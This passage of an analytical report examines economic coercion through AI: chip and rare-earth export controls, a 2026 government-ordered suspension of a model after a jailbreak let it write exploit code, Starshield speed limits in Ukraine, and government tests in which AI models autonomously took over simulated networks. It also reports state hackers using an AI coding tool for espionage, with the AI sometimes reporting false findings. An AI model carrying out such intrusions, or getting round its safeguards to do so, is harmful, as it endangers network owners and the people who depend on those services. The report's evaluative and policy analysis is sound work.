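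China wanted to replace foreign chips long before the US export controls of 2022. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates China's plan to lead the world in semiconductors by 2030 to 2014. The controls gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to follow this policy, and critics say China learned to do without American chips because of them. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to almost nothing by November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Software still holds Chinese companies back, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

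Beijing's response to the H200 is strong evidence that replacing American chips has become a policy in its own right. About 600,000 H200s are sitting in Hong Kong because China has not approved large imports, according to Reuters sources cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to roughly 30% of China's total compute at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate. In mainland China, an eight-chip H200 server costs over $900,000, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing is making its own companies pay heavily to avoid depending on a supplier that has changed its mind so often. If the United States was selling the H200 to restore that dependence, it seems to have acted too late.

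Investors expected the November rule to have both effects. Shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6% the day after its release, while SMIC's rose by as much as 9%, The Business Times reports. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI meaningfully so far, while also making China's chip industry harder to threaten later.

### China's mineral controls and what they obtained

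China's own controls began as retaliation. In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip rules, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it required export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. If Lutnick described the July deal correctly, the licensing requirement helped China regain access to the H20 chip.

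On 9 October 2025 China went much further, with new rules covering five more rare earths, battery materials and processing equipment. The rules also applied to goods made in other countries if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value (Mondaq, *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials*, 2025). Comparable American rules usually start at 25% American content, or 10% for some destinations. China also copied the affiliates rule by covering firms at least 50% owned by those on its own lists. Its Commerce Ministry published no demand, but a spokesman presented the measures partly as a response to that rule, which was then ten days old.

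Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. He and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on a one-year truce. China suspended its October controls and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. In return, according to Antena 3's *China ridică temporar restricțiile*, the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points, kept higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended and postponed the affiliates rule. BIS first postponed the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). It has since extended the postponement, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

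The clearest concession to China's pressure was on the affiliates rule. Washington attributed the tariff cut to Chinese promises on fentanyl, and China also agreed to buy soybeans. China did not get Blackwell chips or an end to the 2022 controls, but it kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April. Its rare-earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were about 20% below their 2022–2024 average, according to customs data in Channel 24's *Торгова війна на паузі* (2026). The case would be doubtful by Pape's strict standard for sanctions, because both sides made threats and concessions. It still shows that a state behind in AI can make the leader back down if it controls a chokepoint further up the supply chain.

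### Pressure on other countries

The November 2026 rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks smugglers are likely to divert them, and adds a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Companies headquartered in the United States can still send chips to their own data centres in the five countries if they file monthly reports. For other applications, BIS will consider how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with American investigators. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A few days before the rule, Malaysia announced that its data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. It may have hoped to avoid restrictions, though the timing alone can't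 prove that.

Some of these countries belong to Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure among friendly states. Early members included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Singapore and Israel, and the UAE joined in January 2026. Its declaration imposes no binding duties. Membership did not exempt Singapore or the UAE from the new licence requirements, and Holland & Knight note that Israeli chip designers may face immediate disruption under another part of the rule.

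On 20 November Trump said that American companies would not be allowed to build data centres abroad, then said that they could but would pay "a tremendous tax". WPXI's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad* reports that he had not yet told his staff about the idea. He gave no rate, date or legal basis, and only Congress can impose taxes. The Remote Access Security Act, which would write controls on cloud access into law, passed the House in January 2026 but has stalled in the Senate. Of these measures, only the BIS rule is in force.

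If the tax became law, other countries would have to send more of their AI work to data centres in the United States, where a president could cut them off more easily. But the tax could also reduce American leverage, because some governments require companies to keep data within their borders and might turn to operators that Washington does not control.

### Which cases were coercion

| Case | Demand on another state | Harm | Condition for relief | Verdict |
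|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 2022–2024 | None known | Imposed | None | Denial |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, December 2024 | None stated | Imposed | Emerged in later talks | Retaliation, then a bargaining chip |
| Chinese rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Implied: drop the affiliates rule | Threatened and partly imposed | Agreed at Busan | Probably coercion |
| Trump's tariff and software threats, October 2025 | Withdraw the rare-earth controls | Threatened | Implied | Coercion |
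| November 2026 rule, towards China | None known | Imposed | None | Denial |
| November 2026 rule, towards the five licence countries | Stop diversion | Imposed, with more threatened | Better enforcement makes licences likelier | Mild coercion |
| Threatened data-centre tax | None | Threatened, against American firms | Build at home | Not coercion of a state |

China's Foreign Ministry called the November rule "a typical act of economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The rule looks more like denial in Schelling's terms, because no known Chinese concession would lift it. Domestic politics may also explain it better than bargaining does. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, a China official under Biden, attributed the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang,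 who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Beijing's reply was closer to coercion. Its Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

Neither side has much reason to trust the other's promises. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. American officials complained that the minerals were arriving too slowly, and Beijing regards the November rule as a breach of the two leaders' agreement. China has not so far cut off minerals in response. On 24 November it extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban, but only until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The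 pause on the October rare-earth controls ends on 10 January, along with the trade truce. Existing data centres have more than five weeks after that to obtain their American licences, so Beijing can still threaten to withhold minerals while Washington decides which data centres may go on serving Chinese companies.

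## Documented cases of models, cloud services and satellite links being cut off

Providers can cut off a model, an email account or a satellite link within minutes, and restore it just as fast, because they still control the equipment it depends on. A chip in a foreign data centre, by contrast, keeps working even if the seller's government later regrets the sale. Services therefore suit coercion better than chips do, because a coercer needs to be able to stop the harm it causes. Companies and governments have cut off all three kinds of service since 2025, but it is often hard to establish who made the decision or what they wanted.

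### How a provider withdraws a service

A company that uses a frontier model usually has an account and a secret key, which its software sends with each request. The provider can cut off one customer by cancelling the key, or a whole country by refusing internet addresses, phone numbers and payment cards from there, as OpenAI did with China in July 2024. Users can evade a country block by connecting through another country. Anthropic closed one loophole in September 2025 by barring companies more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported countries, including China, no matter where those companies operate.

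SpaceX has finer control over Starlink, its satellite internet service. Because the network tracks each terminal's location and speed, the company can disable terminals in one area, or above a certain speed, without affecting the rest.

Governments mostly cut off access through the company that provides the service. American sanctions law forbids US companies to serve anyone on the sanctions list without a licence. Export control law requires a licence to send controlled technology abroad, and treats releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". In October 2019 Adobe said it would close every account in Venezuela to comply with an order by President Trump, then kept them open after the US government gave it a licence.

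A provider may also have to obey governments other than its own. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the email of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara complained that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and went to court in Delhi. Microsoft restored the service within days.

### The June 2026 order

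On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

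The government cited national security but gave no details in the letter. It was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the results are right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could have got from a Chinese model.

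Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. It objected that nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall.

The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Its legal basis was unclear, as The Economist's leader in The Straits Times pointed out. The difficulty is that foreign users get answers from Anthropic's model but never receive the model itself. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes earlier BIS advice that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules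 because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. That advice was about computing in general, but similar reasoning might apply to a model on its owner's servers. Anthropic complied under protest and the controls lasted only 18 days, so the legal question remains open.

Anthropic was already in dispute with the administration, having refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. After contract talks broke down, the Defense Department declared the company a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Dario Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The order may have been a sincere response to the jailbreak, a way to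 discipline a defiant company, or both.

The Economist suspected that officials wanted to shut off Fable 5 for everyone and targeted foreigners only as a way to do it. The outcome supports this. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out, and foreign users regained access at the same time as Americans.

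On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, so sources give different dates for the end of the ban. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and a share of its compute for research.

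The order fails the first part of Schelling's test as pressure on other states, since no foreign government is known to have received a demand. It shows only that the US government can remove an American model from use worldwide within hours. It looks much more like coercion of Anthropic. Wingrove and Metz report that officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, and the officials did lift them. The 1996 encryption offer also made relief conditional on American industry meeting demands.

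The order is also weak evidence of how much harm a cut-off would do. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few foreign firms can have depended on it, and they could go back to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous public model. An order covering all of a developer's models would be much more disruptive.

### Selective access to Mythos and GPT-5.6

Anthropic was already restricting access to its strongest models before the government intervened. In April it gave an earlier Mythos model to a limited group, warning that the model's ability to find vulnerabilities made wider release too risky. By early June, about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had access through this programme, Project Glasswing. Anthropic planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

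After the June order, the company had to coordinate that expansion with the government. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. The European Commission was still negotiating for access on 1 July and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. A Commission spokesman said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation" in a planned technology dialogue with Washington, which would probably cover frontier models. The remark suggests that the Commission expected pressure over its rules, but it is not evidence that American officials offered Mythos in exchange for changing them.

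At the US government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in late June only to a small group of customers the government had approved. It planned a wider release within weeks. Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June asking developers to voluntarily submit new models for 30 days of cybersecurity testing.

These arrangements partly resemble the hierarchy of access that The Economist described, although most Americans had to wait too. Even a short wait could matter in cyber security, because an attacker with a slightly better model needs to find only one vulnerability that the defender's model missed. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set the controls instead of having the controls imposed on them.

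### The International Criminal Court's email

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Trump authorised sanctions on court officials in February 2025, and the first target was the prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

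Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. This would be consistent with Khan losing his account while the court kept its contract. Claims that Microsoft cut off the whole court go too far, but it remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision to disconnect Khan.

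The sanctions were coercive, although they targeted an international court rather than a state. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Washington wanted the court to drop its investigation of Israeli leaders, formally close an investigation of American troops in Afghanistan, and change its founding treaty to protect Trump and his senior officials from prosecution. If it refused, the United States might sanction the court as a whole. American suppliers would then need licences to go on serving it, and without them the court could lose much more than one mailbox.

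If the United States sanctioned a foreign ministry, existing sanctions law would normally require American AI developers to close its accounts. But US pressure had not persuaded the International Criminal Court to withdraw its warrants by the end of 2025, and the court had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

### Satellite services in Ukraine

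Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink since 2022. Its drones also use Starshield, which SpaceX sells to governments as a military service. According to Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*, the two services differ mainly in branding there, because the Starshield terminals use the same satellites and receivers as household Starlink.

In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink unless Ukraine signed a deal on its minerals. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, denied the report. The next month Poland's foreign minister warned that his government, which was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service, might have to find another supplier. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied that nobody had threatened to disconnect Ukraine and that it would have lost the war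 long ago without Starlink, according to Postimees' *Rubio Sikorskile*.

In a clearer case that same month, the United States paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine and suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government website that supplied commercial satellite images. American officials indicated that progress towards peace talks could end the pause. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed its help. The case passes the first three parts of the test, and the pressure won a real concession. However, the images were only a small part of that pressure, and the loss of weapons and intelligence probably mattered more.

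The dispute of October 2026 was about Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries, which Trump blamed for high energy prices before the midterm elections. On 9 October his envoys told Ukrainian officials in Miami that Washington was frustrated because Ukraine had ignored repeated requests to stop the strikes. American officials also threatened to withhold intelligence about Russian missile launches, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). On the night of 14 October, Starshield stopped working on fast-moving drones. The next day it worked again, but only at speeds up to 160 km/h.

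Drones flying above the limit lost their connection and crashed. Ukraine uses Starshield to guide attacks on Russian supply lines and to steer interceptors towards Russian jet-powered drones, which can fly at 450 km/h or more. The slowdown also endangered Americans, because a congressional delegation was in Kyiv at the time.

Those who might have ordered the limit gave conflicting accounts of it, and so did officials and journalists' sources.

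| Date in 2026 | Source of the account | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October | Two US officials and one Western official, to Reuters | The order came from inside the White House |
| 15 October | Musk | The US military or the president decides on Starshield limits |
| 17 October | Rubio | "It wasn't deliberate" and nobody ordered it |
| 17 October | Axios | Musk proposed the limit and Trump agreed |
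| 20 October | The Wall Street Journal's sources | Musk ordered it, and one source said he had discussed it with Trump first |
| 21 October | Rubio | SpaceX decides, under a private contract |
| 21 October | Trump | He did not know who did it and was not involved |
| 18 November | Musk | He does not control Starshield, and its rules have not changed |

Rubio's first explanation is hard to believe. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said specialists had tested terminals in the European Union at 180 km/h without losing the connection, according to Sega's *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (2026). This limit applied at a round number of miles per hour and not in the EU, whereas a software fault in July 2025 had interrupted Starlink around the world. Rubio also claimed that Ukraine had no access to Starshield, but TVN24's *Rubio o systemie satelitarnym* cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that the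 Pentagon had signed a contract to extend Ukraine's access.

Mint quotes Rubio as later saying, "We cannot direct a private company," but the Commerce Department had directed Anthropic four months earlier. A different law might apply to SpaceX, but the Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer, so the government had plenty of influence even without a formal order.

Zelenskyy thought the limit came from Washington. In Sega's account, he said his generals and government regarded it as a "message" from the American government. Babel's *Zelensky said that the order to restrict "Starlink" operations in Ukraine* translates the word as "instruction". The difference matters because a message to Kyiv would be part of a bargain, while an instruction to SpaceX would show only who ordered the limit.

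The known facts partly fit coercion. The United States had made a demand, American officials had threatened harm, and somebody then inflicted a different harm. But Babel reports that Ukraine had agreed to pause its strikes on Russian refineries and did not resume them until 15 October, so the limit was imposed while Ukraine was complying. It might have been punishment for earlier strikes, or for Zelenskyy's public criticism of Trump's deal to import Russian diesel. Musk gave another possible motive when he accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for lethal attacks.

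No American official publicly said what Ukraine had to do to have the speed limit lifted. Ukraine's defence ministry announced on 24 October that the service was stable above 400 km/h, but nobody has shown that Ukraine made a concession in return. If Washington was behind the limit, secrecy protected it from blame at home but made it harder for Kyiv to understand what Washington wanted.

The limit returned in early November. On 12 November, Zelenskyy complained of disruption along the entire front line and in Russian-occupied areas (Reuters, *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*, 2026). SpaceX called this false and said nothing had changed (Altman, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, 2026). Two Ukrainian soldiers told Cook that the restrictions were still in place on 16 November (*The real cost of Ukraine's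 Starshield limits*, 2026).

Some Ukrainian officials believed the second limit was meant to make Kyiv give up territory during peace talks. That would be a far larger demand than a pause in refinery strikes, and the evidence is mostly that the disruption coincided with the talks. Whoever was responsible, the restriction returned within three weeks, which gives Ukraine little reason to believe another concession would end the pressure for good. Ukraine is building its own satellite network, but its officials admit it will not come close to replacing SpaceX's.

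### Whether anyone has traded model access for a concession

There appears to be no documented case in which a government offered or withheld access to an AI model to win a specific concession from another state. Governments could have done this privately, and frontier models have been strategically important for only a short time, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that it has never happened.

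A draft letter from the US State Department comes fairly close to threatening a cutoff, though the reported passages do not threaten to take away anyone's models. NDTV's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Competition With China* carries an August 2026 Reuters report on the draft, which was addressed to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The letter would warn them that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and a competing Chinese initiative. Kazakhstan, which has large mineral reserves, had joined both. The demand and the penalty are explicit, but Reuters could not determine when Washington would send the letter or whether officials might change it first. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the benefits of membership as shared investment opportunities and joint projects.

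In August 2025, Trump threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology companies with higher tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips unless they removed those measures. This was a compellent threat that directly used the American lead in AI. It is unclear how seriously he meant the part about chips, and the United States did not carry it out in the following months.

Most American pressure over digital rules has used tariffs rather than cutoffs. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of its 3% tax on large technology companies' digital revenue and promised to announce a new tariff within a week. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due, and the talks resumed. This was successful coercion, and it benefited companies that develop AI. But Trump threatened Canada's access to the American market, which he could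 have done even if the United States had no AI industry. The case therefore supports Hirschman's argument about trade more than the claim that an AI lead gives a state power over others.

Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement in September 2025 that included cooperation on AI. The United States suspended it that December. British officials attributed the suspension to American frustration over trade barriers such as food standards, and the digital services tax was also in dispute. Washington was withholding AI cooperation to get concessions on other subjects, but it was not cutting British users off from models.

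### What cut-offs cost the leader

A provider loses sales during a cut-off and may lose customers afterwards. As an invented example, suppose American developers earn 80 a year from foreign customers. An 18-day ban on all their models would cost them about 4. If a tenth of those customers then stopped trusting them and left for good, the developers would lose another 8 every year, which would match the cost of the ban within six months.

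American diplomats spent part of July trying to limit that second consequence. Rubio sent them talking points denying that the United States had a "kill switch" and told them to argue against foreign efforts to build rival AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech*. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the June order had proved the switch existed and that Washington was willing to use it. His colleague Aura Salla said Trump's threats against Denmark had already destroyed trust. Edward Fishman sympathised with the security concerns behind the order, but thought Trump's use of tariffs and sanctions against friends made it hard for the diplomats to persuade others.

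Political anger doesn't necessarily lead to lost sales. The EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica within two weeks of the order, and the Commission was still asking for Mythos. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI developer Cohere, said governments are working with American technology where they can and building around it where they can't. Governments that do this would remain dependent on American technology for now but become harder to threaten later.

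The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that blocking legitimate foreign customers mostly sends their demand to competitors. The loss may be larger in AI than in other industries because developers use customer data and feedback to improve their models. Sytsma's growth model includes the same effect. A state that uses its AI lead to coerce others could therefore reduce that lead.

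Officials decide whether to impose these costs, but companies bear most of them. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing shortly before the June order, and Bove notes that the government's power to switch off its models is now a risk to those plans. A government might therefore accept losses that a company would not, although companies can lobby against such measures, as the software industry did over encryption.

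China may face the same choice. In July, officials there discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to Straight Arrow News' *China weighs pulling AI models as US reliance comes into focus*. Since February, Chinese models have made up more than 30% of American companies' weekly usage on OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many developers. Restrictions would hurt some of those companies, especially if the rules covered the cheap open-weight models that many now use. But Beijing could not recall models that Chinese developers have already published, so its main threat would be to withhold future ones.

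## Tests and incidents bearing on AI cyber attack as a means of pressure

Cyber attack could put pressure on a country that buys nothing from the leading AI state, whereas withholding services works only against countries that use them. It is therefore relevant to the premise that other states cannot defend themselves against the leader's AI. The evidence that AI can break into computer networks became much stronger during 2026, but there appears to be no public case of a state using AI hacking to win a concession from another.

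### How a break-in could become leverage

Suppose country A wants country B to repeal its tax on A's technology firms. A's hackers break into B's power companies, water utilities and payment systems months in advance but disrupt nothing. A then cuts the power to one town for an hour, tells B's government privately that it was responsible, and warns that larger cities will lose power unless B repeals the tax. Coercion requires a demand, harm and a condition for relief, and this example has all three.

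Criminals do something similar with ransomware, scrambling a victim's files and demanding payment for the key. In 2022 the Conti gang crippled several Costa Rican ministries this way and demanded up to $20 million. Costa Rica declared a national emergency and refused to pay.

A state that threatens to cause blackouts may lose its access to the grid before it can act. Conti did not have this problem, because it had already locked the files and Costa Rica gained little by finding out how the gang had got in. A has to leave B's power grid running until it carries out its threat, which gives B time to look for the intruders. The more A reveals to make the threat believable, the easier it is for B to find the access and close it. If A reveals nothing, B may think it is bluffing. This difficulty hardly arises with conventional weapons, because a tank is just as dangerous after the other side has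 photographed it. The RAND analyst Martin Libicki examined the difficulty in *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (2013).

AI might reduce this difficulty by making lost access easier to replace. In a hypothetical example, A gains access to two more of B's networks each month, and B finds and closes 10% of A's total each month, so the total settles at 20. A demonstration then prompts B to search thoroughly, which leaves A with four, and A needs about five months to get back to ten. If AI lets A gain 20 a month instead, A has more than 20 again within a month of the search and can carry out a second demonstration and a third. But this assumes that B searches no faster than before, and B may have AI too.

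Easy access to B's networks would not solve A's other problems. Making a demand reveals A as the attacker, which invites retaliation. A also has trouble assuring B that the pressure has ended, because B cannot easily check that A's hackers have left its networks, whereas it can see whether A has lifted a tariff.

### Volt Typhoon and the record of cyber coercion

The best-known example of hackers gaining access in advance for a later attack is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that Microsoft named and exposed in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies said the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and had kept some of its access for at least five years. Its targets did not fit ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that China was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China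 denies this. There is no public proof that the group used AI, and it started well before language models could have helped much.

China made no public demand. But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024 had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as a warning. If they were right, China was using its access to deter the United States, and it risked less by hinting at that access because the United States had already found much of it.

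In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and judged that 11 of them, about 6%, won a concession. That is far below the rates researchers have found for sanctions or military threats.

Scholars disagree about what the figure means. The data include espionage, in which the attacker usually wants the documents themselves and makes no demand. If, to use an invented number, only 55 of the 192 operations had come with a demand, the same 11 concessions would be a 20% success rate, the rate Sechser and Fuhrmann found for nuclear-armed challengers. Richard Harknett and Max Smeets object more broadly to judging cyber operations by concessions. They argue that states use these operations to accumulate gains over time, for example by stealing industrial secrets for years, and do not need the victim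 to agree to anything.

Harknett and Smeets may well be right about where the value of hacking lies, but their argument gives no reason to expect more from cyber coercion. Valeriano and his co-authors also think that cyber operations work best alongside other forms of pressure. Their count probably misses some secret concessions, and it ends years before AI could run an attack. The 6% figure is therefore little more than a starting point for estimates about AI.

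### How well AI models attack test networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks for a model to attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

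A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a range the April version had failed. This range focuses on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, so it is closer than The Last Ones to what a state would need to threaten a power or water supply.

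| Range | Model | Runs in which the model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

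AISI also measures progress with shorter tasks that each test a particular hacking skill. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The length grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

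Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI cannot tell by how much because it has too few long tasks. Its longest takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more every time. AISI had also limited how much text each model could process, because without the limit the success rates were too high to calculate a task length.

A stronger result came on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with better security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems and gave them no further guidance. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that the two models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, while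 the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time and cost of a successful run as 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower price, a hundred successful runs would cost about $17,000 in computing. A state that could break into networks this cheaply would lose little if a target shut it out of one.

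### Why real networks are harder

The Last Ones has no active defenders and lacks many ordinary security tools. A model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, and it starts with a foothold that a real attacker would first have to gain. Success there is good evidence that a model can take over a small, badly protected network once it has a foothold, but it doesn't show whether the model would get past a competent security team.

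Zero Energy addresses only part of this objection. Its machines had automated protection, but no people or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking and one of the usual Windows protections. The network was small and, unusually for a company today, used no cloud services. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

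Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reviewed the design of the range, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees.

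The AISI ranges also leave out what a coercing state would find hardest, because they end when the model gains control. The state would have to stay hidden for months, then cause a blackout of roughly the intended size and be able to end it when the target complies. Volt Typhoon's hackers stayed hidden for months without any known help from AI, and no published AISI range tests whether a model can control the size of a blackout or end it on demand.

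### What attackers have used AI for

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it confidently linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points in each attack. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that turned out not to work, or secrets that were already public. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for them to check its account.

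By August 2026 attackers could use a free program instead of building such a system themselves. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that the program, ARTEX, connects a language model to ordinary hacking tools and lets the model run most of an intrusion. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies still circulate. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026) reports that both criminals and states use it.

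Security companies have attributed some of these attacks to Chinese groups. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports CrowdStrike's finding that the espionage group Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. Microsoft blamed another China-aligned group, Storm-0940, for an October attack that used a backup service to reach that service's customers. The FBI says the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customer accounts, but iAfrica reports that the group only tried to enter that many. The security firm Huntress confirmed at least 162 break-ins. If those counts are roughly right, AI is letting attackers try far more targets, though most attempts fail.

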